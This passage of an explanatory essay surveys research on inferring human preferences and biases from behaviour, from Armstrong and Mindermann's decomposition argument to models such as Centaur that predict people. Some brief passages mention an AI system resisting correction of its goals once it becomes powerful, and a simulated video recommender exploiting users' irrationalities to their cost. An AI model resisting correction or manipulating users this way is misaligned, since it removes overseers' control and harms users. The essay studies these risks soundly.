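They offer three arguments for it. The first is that human biases are intricate. A full account of Alice must include how strongly arbitrary numbers influence the prices she offers, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can calculate her regret in every possible situation from a planner and a reward function, so the pair must contain a lot of numerical information about her mistakes. The degenerate pairs contain almost none, because they imply that she makes either no mistakes or one at every step.

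The second argument is that a sensible account depends on the judgement of whoever gives it, and people's judgements vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers to Allais's problem were rational, the replies differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. On this view, an account of Alice contains information about the person giving it that is not in her policy.

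Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as indicative, but not as proof.

A critic can grant that the sensible account is very complex and still deny the conjecture, because Alice's behaviour is very complex too. The conjecture depends on whether the sensible account is more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour, and that program might itself contain the sensible account. A conventional chess program, for example, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. A table of its move in every possible position would be astronomically long, and the shortest program that produces the table is probably the chess program itself, including its scoring rule and search. For this agent, the sensible decomposition would be about as short as any description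 of its behaviour, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they need extra instructions.

The information about Alice's mistakes doesn't settle the matter either. Let π* be the shortest program for her policy π, and B the list of her mistakes. Up to a small constant, the shortest program that outputs both π and B is longer than π* by K(B | π*), the number of further bits needed to find her mistakes given π*. This number could be small if π* works by applying biases to goals, but huge if it works in some other way. Nobody has a simple method for extracting the mistakes, which is some evidence that the number is large, though nobody has ever had π* to test a method on.

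The reviewer who asked about the constant also called the conjecture a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour but contained no human data. The conjecture seems likely to hold for people, since as far as anyone knows their brains are not organised like chess programs. But it's a claim about how brains work, and the theorems don't support it.

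### Reusable parts and faster programs

Programmers keep code short by dividing it into reusable parts, and preferences might be such a part. Suppose we describe an ice hockey match move by move. At the start of the second period, the teams change ends and every player starts skating the other way. If the description has a separate entry for the net each team is trying to score in, we need to correct only that entry instead of making changes throughout.

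This is a good reason to expect short descriptions of people to contain something like goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to separate goals from biases where we would. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, expects that any variable that is simple to extract from a policy will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases. He thinks the effect of an arbitrary number on what someone will pay for chocolate is formally very close to a taste for chocolate. Similarly, the brain appears to reuse part of its machinery for disgust in moral judgements about purity. A compact description might keep such pairs together because they work alike, even though we would call one a mistake and the other a value.

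According to Armstrong and Mindermann, other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising pairs that take long to run would count against the greedy planner, which has to run Alice's policy once for every action it considers, but the indifferent planner runs it only once. And if planners may inspect a reward function's code, a greedy planner can detect that the code merely wraps a policy and run that policy directly.

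Another proposal is to limit the complexity of only one component. This doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, or the greedy pair, whose planner is about as simple as possible. One could also require the two components to be about equally complex. But a pair that uses the indifferent construction for half of all situations and the greedy one for the other half would meet this requirement and still contain no information about what Alice wants.

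### The comparison with physics

The argument might seem to prove too much, since a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws, and this division also has degenerate versions. For example, the universe could have started out empty, under a law that specifies everything that happened afterwards, but few physicists would give up Occam's razor because of this.

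*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Because the two theories make the same predictions, no observation could favour one over the other, and an engineer can use either. The choice matters with preferences, because two accounts of Alice can predict the same behaviour forever and still lead an AI system that maximises her reward to do entirely different things. In a discussion of this example, someone suggested that an AI system might conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they want more, and that people who never try it are making a mistake.

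The answer is incomplete because physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that only lists actual events can't do this. But a complete policy covers what Alice would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Her behaviour still doesn't show whether she would be making a mistake.

### Adding obvious constraints

Most people would immediately rule out the degenerate accounts. One commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen. He could have stabbed himself, but he made a sandwich. He thought this was enough to reject any account on which he had wanted to stab himself.

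Armstrong replied that excluding any particular account is easy, but a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Adding constraints until only the sensible account is left amounts to writing it out by hand. The commenter objected that a single well-chosen example excludes a large share of the harmful accounts and that machine learning could do the rest.

Neither of them knew how many examples would be enough. In the best case, each answer to a yes-or-no question about Alice halves the remaining candidates, so 20 answers could reduce them to about a millionth. That would leave only a few candidates out of a few million, but it would barely help if a description of her values takes millions of bits, unless the examples generalise.

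Constraints that seem obvious can also be wrong. Another commenter proposed that the planner should do much better than chance at achieving the person's goals, and that the goals should be simple. He acknowledged that this would tend to pick out simple means to many ends, such as increasing entropy. Requiring the planner to beat chance might even exclude the truth. People's actions could be having effects that nobody yet understands, which make the future worse by their own standards than random actions would. An AI system that assumed people do better than chance might then infer that they want the bad outcome.

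### How people do it

People are fairly good at working out what others want, even though Theorem 1 applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

One assumption described in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that anger isn't a pleasant state for them. Other assumptions cover conflicts within a person, such as whether their moral values matter more than their tastes, and how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error in the data.

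It is less clear where the assumptions come from. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that "Alice wants to write" is an interpretation of Alice rather than a fact about her. People agree on such interpretations because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy, which they use to model others as versions of themselves. Armstrong was replying to a reader who had suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes in a perfectly backwards way. He grants that the first description comes more easily to us, but denies that this makes it more likely to be true. He thinks a system without our empathy would find it simpler to assume that people are fully rational than to model them as we do, just as electromagnetism is a much simpler explanation of lightning than "Thor is angry".

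People's agreement does little to show whether he is right, since two thermometers with the same fault also agree. Their success at predicting one another is harder to dismiss. Armstrong explains it by proposing that our goals, our behaviour and our ability to predict one another evolved together, so that the brain uses its own goals to predict other people. If so, something in the brain corresponds to the goals people attribute to one another, and a short description of a person might well include it. This possibility makes the conjecture less certain than Armstrong and Mindermann suggest.

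It would also help anyone who wants to teach these assumptions to a machine. In Armstrong's "optimistic scenario", people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system learns the categories well enough to understand psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. Without those labelled examples, these texts are only more behaviour to predict. The writers might be sincere, or they might be like dishonest politicians, whose speeches tell us little about what they believe.

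In his pessimistic scenario, the system makes large errors as soon as it goes beyond the few labelled examples, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Reading more wouldn't fix this, because the system would need to understand preferences to interpret what it reads. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, just as it wouldn't help someone sort pictures into categories that nobody has properly defined.

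### Knowing only part of the answer

Gorman and Armstrong examine how dangerous a system could be if it learns a lot about people before it can separate their preferences from their biases. They express the earlier result as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Learning a person's full policy gives less information than learning their preferences and irrationalities, so normative assumptions have to supply the rest. Until the system has those assumptions, it knows how people will react to anything it does, but not what they want. If developers add the assumptions by trial and error, the system could become powerful during this period and resist further corrections to its goals.

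Gorman and Armstrong simulate a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day and gets a reward if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre, and five concern irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. If Δ<sub>R</sub> and Δ<sub>p</sub> measure how far the video is from matching the user on each set of features, the probability that the user finishes it is

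exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²).

The value to the user is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², where zero is the value of doing something else. Suppose the first video has Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.05 and Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.5, and the second has 0.2 and 0.05. The user has a 58 per cent chance of finishing the first video and would gain 5. The system recommends the second, which the user has a 78 per cent chance of finishing, although the user would lose 10.

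On average across 150 simulated users, a system given both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, with an average value to them of about −2.4. A system that chose the video that best matched their preferences got them to finish only about 46 per cent, with an average value of about +3. Two other systems were initially given only one of these kinds of information. They were equally successful at getting people to watch, but the one given only the irrationalities did more harm at first.

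Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it's more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. The simulation partly assumes this, because it defines a match with users' irrationalities as something that makes them watch but doesn't benefit them. They recommend that AI systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. But a system that knows what people want and observes what they do can work out their biases from the difference. In the simulation, the system that started with only users' preferences soon learned their irrationalities from what they watched, and the value of its recommendations to them fell towards −2.4 as well.

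## Models that assume or learn human biases

If behaviour alone can't show which of Alice's actions are mistakes, the investigator has to supply a theory of her mistakes. The investigator can take this theory from psychology and write it into the planner by hand, or learn the planner from data with some outside help. The accuracy of either method depends on its assumptions, so it matters how large the errors are when those assumptions are slightly false.

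### Temptation and false belief in one model

Evans and colleagues placed Alice in a *gridworld*, a map on which a simulated person moves one square at a time. It contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. A person in this world values an action a in state s by

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected EU of her next action, at delay d + 1.

Here d is how far in the future the action lies and k is the strength of the discounting. She is noisily rational about these values.

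Her plans depend on how she predicts that next action. A *naive* planner assumes that she will see the options at the shop door as she sees them from home. A *sophisticated* planner knows that the delay will be zero at the door, so she predicts her own choice correctly. Alice is naive. Her friend Beth has the same utilities, 10 for the café and 6 for doughnuts, but is sophisticated. With k = 1, Beth knows that she would choose the doughnuts if she took the short route. From home, the doughnuts again look worth 1.5, while a detour that reaches the café in five steps looks worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so she takes the detour.

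The model represents false beliefs as probabilities, such as an 85 per cent chance that a shop is open, which the person updates when she sees its door. Suppose Beth's detour passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence about her taste for them if she knew it was closed. An investigator therefore has to infer her beliefs and tastes together. Evans and colleagues do this by calculating a probability for every combination of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner, starting from a uniform prior over a limited range of each.

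A table can show a small version of this calculation, using invented numbers. Over three days, Alice eats doughnuts, takes a detour to the café, and eats doughnuts again. Suppose there are only two possible explanations of her behaviour. In the first, she prefers the café but gives in to temptation half the time. In the second, she prefers doughnuts and eats them nine times in ten.

| | Prefers the café, gives in to temptation | Prefers doughnuts |
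|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the three lunches | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Posterior probability | 0.125 / 0.206 ≈ 0.61 | 0.081 / 0.206 ≈ 0.39 |

Alice probably prefers the café, although she ate there only once, because the detour would be very surprising if she preferred doughnuts. But the answer depends on the prior. An investigator who initially gave temptation a probability of 0.25 would raise it to only about 0.34 and conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

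Given a similar set of three lunches, the full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same lunches to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café. They also asked people to explain a single walk like Alice's or Beth's with no background about the walker. The three explanations people gave most often were also the three the model ranked highest, with temptation behind false beliefs and a simple preference for one branch over the other. Temptation explains a single walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, because the walker would have resisted if the café were much better.

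The agreement is weaker support than it appears. The 54 per cent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The walker is also fictional, so nobody can check whether the people or the model were right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

Some evidence suggests that people start from wrong assumptions when they infer others' preferences. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants alternated between choosing how to split payoffs with another player and predicting such choices. When choosing, they disliked being ahead more than being behind, but they initially expected other players to have the opposite preference. They revised their beliefs about individual players as they watched them choose, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

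### Learning the planner from data

Writing biases into a model by hand works only for biases that somebody has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to learn the planner by training a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into a policy. With the network fixed, they could then search for the reward function that would make it output the observed policy.

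Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. The behaviour could still come from a planner that minimises reward, paired with the negated reward function. To rule this out, they also assumed either that the investigator knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those, or that the person is close to optimal. For the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

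Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated demonstrators in gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares. Six chose without noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much of the attainable reward an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward function. Each figure is the average for one group, calculated from the reported scores.

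| How the investigator models the planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned by starting close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

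Learning the planner raised the average score by 7 to 10 points over the better of the two assumptions. An investigator who knew which demonstrators were noisy, and picked the better assumption for each group, would already have averaged about 86 per cent. Removing the need for this knowledge therefore explains nearly all of the 7 points, but only about 6 of the 10. The rest came mainly from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, for whom the planner learned from known rewards scored about 99 per cent, compared with about 76 for the assumption of noisy rationality. For the demonstrators without noise, five of whom had a systematic bias, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimality. An exact calculation on the same false assumption scored higher than all of them, because the networks plan only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that the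 loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning. That holds for the demonstrators without noise, but for the noisy ones the exact calculation did far worse.

Learning the details of the planner from the data also depended on the extra premise that the person was trying to succeed. When Shah and colleagues did not start the planner close to optimal, the inferred rewards earned less than 3 per cent of what was attainable.

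Assuming known rewards instead creates a different problem. The network in the third row was trained on 7,000 policies, each paired with its correct reward function. To train it on real people, somebody would first need another method of finding out what those people wanted in thousands of cases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the behaviour model from data, which raises the same question of where the correct examples come from.

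### The cost of a wrong model

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and an investigator tries to infer R, the value she places on finishing, from her behaviour. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days, an investigator who assumes she is rational apart from some noise is therefore very confident that R is below 1 and that she hardly cares about finishing. An investigator who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this.

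A wrong model can predict a person's behaviour more accurately than a nearly correct one. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that identifies her goal but contains small errors about how she pursues it could easily be right less often, and an investigator who picks the more accurate theory would then pick the wrong one.

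Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases and inferred their rewards by assuming they were noisily rational. The inferred rewards were sometimes further from the truth than the investigator's prior, so it would have been better not to observe the person at all. For example, someone who can see only a few steps ahead will take a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a large one further away. An investigator who assumes noisy rationality can make sense of her choice only by concluding that the small reward is worth almost as much to her as the large one. Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model often suffices. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality.

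*Supervised Reward Inference* cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong behaviour model almost always yields a wrong reward function. But *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong estimate of how noisy a demonstrator is will only multiply the inferred rewards by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the demonstrator is slightly wrong about the task's purpose, however, the estimated reward has a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove.

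Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias designed by an adversary can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so more accurate human models give better reward estimates.

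A choice between two options shows how both can be true. For a noisily rational person with α = 1 who chooses the café with probability p, the gap in utility is log(p / (1 − p)). If p is 0.999, the gap is 6.9, and if p is 0.9999, it is 9.2. A bias that moves her from one to the other alters less than one choice in a thousand but changes the inferred gap by 2.3. When p is about 0.73, the same shift changes the gap by less than 0.005. Errors stay small where behaviour responds strongly to what a person wants, but they can be very large where she would act in nearly the same way across a wide range of utilities.

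The mistake can also be in the form of the utility function rather than the planner. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate formulas for how people value their own payoff, another person's payoff and the gap between them. They warn that if a formula lacks a term for altruism, concern for others will show up as dislike of inequality. A simple case shows why. Suppose someone values a stranger's payoff at 0.2 times her own and doesn't care about inequality. An economist fits the formula

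own payoff − β × (amount by which she is ahead),

which has no term for altruism. While she is ahead, this equals (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the stranger's payoff, so β = 1/6 gives the stranger exactly 0.2 times her own weight. The formula fits every choice she makes between splits that leave her ahead, and describes her as feeling guilty about inequality. Once she falls behind, it wrongly predicts that she stops caring about the stranger.

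To separate such motives, Stanley and colleagues drew both players' payoffs at random instead of using a few hand-picked splits. With the formula they selected, most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. These weights are for small payoffs in an anonymous game. The researchers deliberately left out reputation, reciprocity and intentions, which probably matter more when Alice decides whether to help a neighbour.

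### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that an observer can often infer a biased person's utility function better than a rational person's, if the observer has a correct model of the bias. In small random worlds, this was true at some strength of every type of bias they tried, except one modelled on prospect theory.

Their clearest example is a simulated driver whose liking for speed the investigator doesn't know. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges into the same gap in traffic whatever her preference, so her behaviour reveals nothing about it. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but tries to overtake by going off the road if she does. The test had four possible reward functions. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, an investigator typically still gave the true one a probability of a quarter, compared with about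 a half for a driver who planned three steps ahead.

Noise can help in the same way. If the café is worth 10 to Alice and she never makes mistakes, she goes there every day, whether doughnuts are worth 9 or 6. If she is noisily rational with α = 1, she mistakenly chooses doughnuts on 27 per cent of days when they are worth 9 and about 2 per cent when they are worth 6, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much more she values the café. Chan and colleagues prove that in some worlds noisily rational behaviour identifies the reward completely, even though rational behaviour carries no information about it.

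This helps only investigators who have an accurate model of the bias. Chan and colleagues concede that a rough model works better than assuming noisy rationality, but is not enough to gain this advantage. Their evidence also comes entirely from simulated people, whose biases they programmed.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, apply a similar idea to assistants that suggest changes to a piece of code or a text. A user may reject a suggestion because it is bad or because it is too much work to check. In their model,

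P(accept) = σ(κ × (gain − ρ × g(distance))),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, κ measures how decisive the user is, g turns the size of the change into the effort of checking it, and ρ is how much that effort weighs with this user. Take κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, a gain equal to the distance, and an effort equal to its square. The user accepts a change of size 1 with a probability of 62 per cent, but a change of size 3, which is three times as valuable to her, with a probability of only 18 per cent. An assistant that ignored the effort would conclude that she dislikes the better version.

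Zhu and colleagues prove that the user will probably reject the suggestions that reveal most about ρ. With these numbers, the most informative size is about 3. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted therefore learns less about why people reject them. In simulations, a planner that took this into account did better than simpler ones when checking was the main constraint. Zhu and colleagues have not yet shown that the formula describes real users, who could also reject suggestions for reasons it leaves out, such as distrust of the assistant.

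### Choices that no framing reverses

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that needs no theory of mistakes. They describe each choice by the menu of options and the *frame*, meaning circumstances that affect the choice but seem irrelevant to the value of the options, such as the order in which they appear. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

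Suppose Alice takes whichever of fruit and cake comes first on a cafeteria counter, but never takes a stale roll when either is available. Then fruit and cake both rank above the roll, and neither ranks above the other. This kind of ranking can leave some pairs unranked, but it can't contain a cycle. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, Alice could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because each would be ruled out by another.

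This gives the investigator something like the set of utility functions that agree with the comparisons Alice makes consistently, however the options are framed. But each extra frame can only remove comparisons, and a few choices that Alice makes when drunk or distracted could remove most of them. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the economist to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic and step into the road, which does not show that they want to be run over. Deciding which choices to discard, however, again requires a normative assumption.

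Other economists try to remove the effects of known biases from people's choices and treat what remains as their true preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this *preference purification* in 2016 and objected that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological factors distort. Nothing in psychology guarantees that such preferences exist. The three imagine a man with perfect information, attention and self-control who still feels more like cake when he sees it first. He has made no reasoning error to correct, so his choice would still depend on the order in which he sees the food.

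The objection applies to the model used by Evans and colleagues. Its undiscounted utility function ranks the café first, and it treats Alice's temptation to buy doughnuts as a distortion. But at the shop door Alice wants doughnuts more, and nothing in the mathematics makes the preference she had at home more authoritative.

The best reply to Infante and colleagues, made by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner agent. Bernheim has since proposed that a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options and would choose differently once she understood them. By this standard, the visitors who looked the wrong way made mistakes, and so did Alice if she walked past an open shop because she thought it was closed. The standard doesn't require her choices to be consistent, and if she understands the options and still wavers, the economist can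 leave them unranked.

The reply works for false beliefs, but it doesn't justify the usual treatment of temptation, because Alice knows exactly what she is choosing when she buys the doughnuts. To call her choice a mistake, the investigator needs another reason, such as Alice's later regret or her willingness to take a detour, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Training people to fit the model

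If people don't behave as the model assumes, researchers can also try to change how people behave. Chan and colleagues suggest training demonstrators to act short-sightedly so machines can learn more from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on real people in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers a reward function from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

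Such judgements can follow different rules. Suppose one delivery van collects two coins while driving away from its destination, and another collects nothing but drives straight towards its destination. Someone who adds up the rewards on each stretch of road prefers the first van. Someone who judges by regret, asking which van made fewer bad decisions, prefers the second. If an algorithm assumes one rule and people use the other, it will learn the wrong rewards.

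Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the reward for every object in a simple driving game, then tried to steer them towards one rule or the other. They had three methods:

- Displaying each path's total reward or regret next to it. About 40 people in each group saw one of these figures or neither. Both figures moved judgements towards the matching rule, and the reward functions learned from those judgements generally led to better driving.
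- Training people to calculate the figure themselves, with ten people in each group. This also moved judgements towards both rules. It improved the learned rewards for the regret rule, but the rewards learned from people trained to add up totals performed comparatively poorly.
- Changing only the wording of the question, which had significant effects for some rules and settings but not others.

When participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the training in adding up rewards carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. Untrained participants were also already closer to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

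Whether training people in how to express preferences measures their preferences or creates them depends on whether they had those preferences beforehand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express a fixed reward function, and their participants did have one, because the experimenters had just taught it to them. In that case, training is like telling someone whether to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because it lets the algorithm interpret the answers correctly without changing the reward function they describe.

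Outside the game, people are not given a reward function. Those who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot seem to have worked out each answer in whatever way the question suggested. Teaching them to add up rewards, or to look for bad decisions, would give them a way to form a preference where they had none, which would make their answers more consistent. The model would fit people better whether the teaching created their preferences or helped to measure existing ones, so a better fit can't show which happened.

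A different experiment could test whether training people to follow a rule changes their values or only how they express them. Investigators would train two groups, each on one of the two rules, and ask both about something that matters to them, such as how a carer should treat an elderly parent. They would then infer a reward function from each group's answers using the rule that group had learned. If people already have the values and the training only changes how they express them, the two reward functions should be the same, apart from sampling error and differences that cannot be detected using these rules. If they differ by more than that, at least one kind of training has altered the values or failed to convey them, but the experiment would not show which of these had happened.

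## Machine-learning models that predict people

Christiano's easy goal inference problem assumes a table of everything a person would do. Nobody has such a table, but language models trained on human behaviour now approximate parts of it.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers first rewrote the records of 160 experiments as text. Each transcript covers one participant's session and gives, in order, the instructions and everything the person saw, chose and learned about the results. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

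Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They left its original parameters unchanged and added 0.15 per cent as many new ones. They excluded a tenth of the participants from the training data. They compared the trained model with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles.

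The table converts their scores into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the response a person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |

In the second row, the new story replaced spaceships hunting for treasure with magic carpets. In the third row, guessing at random would give 33 per cent, so little of what the psychologists' model had learned with two machines carried over to three. The comparison somewhat disadvantages these older models. Researchers usually fit them to each participant separately, but here each model had one set of parameters for everybody, and on the altered tasks it kept the parameters from the most similar familiar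 experiment.

### Objections to Centaur

A model can predict people's choices well for the wrong reason. If people tend to repeat their last choice, for example, a model could score well by using only that choice. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur for this on four tasks by deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they left only the past choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, although it did worse in every altered condition than with the original text.

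Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left their past choices in place. This removed about three quarters of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants in familiar experiments, though larger models did better in unfamiliar experiments.

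Another objection, which matters more to anyone who hopes to question a simulated person, is that Centaur can fail to act like a person when it makes all the choices itself. It normally predicts a person's next choice after seeing their real choices up to that point. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let it play whole games by itself. In one game, the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A rule that always repeats the last choice would predict most of a player's moves, but it would never switch machines if it played the game itself. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. It also made far more errors than people did in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

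The two teams disagree about whether Centaur plays like people in a game where people try the less familiar slot machine more often when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the game alone and reported that it won about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine at each stage, which can't always be seen from an average score, and found that the number of turns left did not affect its play the way it affects people's.

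The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers is a harsher critic of Centaur. His team's tests, described in Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, found that it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* also argues that even perfect prediction would not explain human cognition. Binz and colleagues partly concede this in their original paper, which leaves turning the model into a theory as the next step. They have since assembled a data set 3.5 times larger, with more kinds of experiment and more diverse participants.

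### Simulating particular people

Psych-101 contains no information about participants' personalities or backgrounds, so Centaur can predict a person's choices only from their earlier choices in the same session. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate particular individuals. The figures here come from a later revision of the study. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for money. The researchers then gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, one person's interview and survey answers and told it to answer withheld questions as that person.

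The simulations gave the same answer as the person to 72.8 per cent of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 92 per cent. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites 85 per cent, the headline figure of the original version, for simulations based on interviews alone.

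Normalised accuracy can make a simulation look better than it is. Always giving the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which becomes 75 per cent when divided by people's own consistency. Before normalisation, that strategy scores 20 points below people's own consistency, and the simulations closed 13.5 points of that gap, or about two thirds.

A simulation can also predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them herself. Suppose she answers yes with probability 0.8 each time she is asked a particular question. Two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, but a simulation that always answers yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 80/68, or 118 per cent.

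The simulations did much worse on the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29. Simulations given only a person's demographic details had an error of 0.27, and predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave 0.28. The players' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, with a correlation of 0.90, so changes of mind don't explain the failure. Park and colleagues attribute it to *hyper-rationality*, meaning that the simulated players stick too closely to the choices that earn them the most money. Training an open model on other participants' data made its simulated players too generous instead.

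This failure is serious for inferring utility functions, because the games measure how much of their own money people will give up for someone else. Two hours of conversation about a person's life did not help the model predict that amount.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that such training consistently makes models worse at predicting people, across model sizes and families. Park and colleagues did not test whether this training caused the hyper-rationality in their games.

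Other errors shrank when the model had more information about the person. Peng and colleagues found that simulations based on demographic details barely distinguish individuals, and Park and colleagues confirmed this. In the later study, demographic simulations agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time, but with a simulation that had no information about anyone 75 per cent of the time. Simulations that also used interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the no-information simulation 64 per cent of the time. Even these simulations exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

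### From predictions to a utility function

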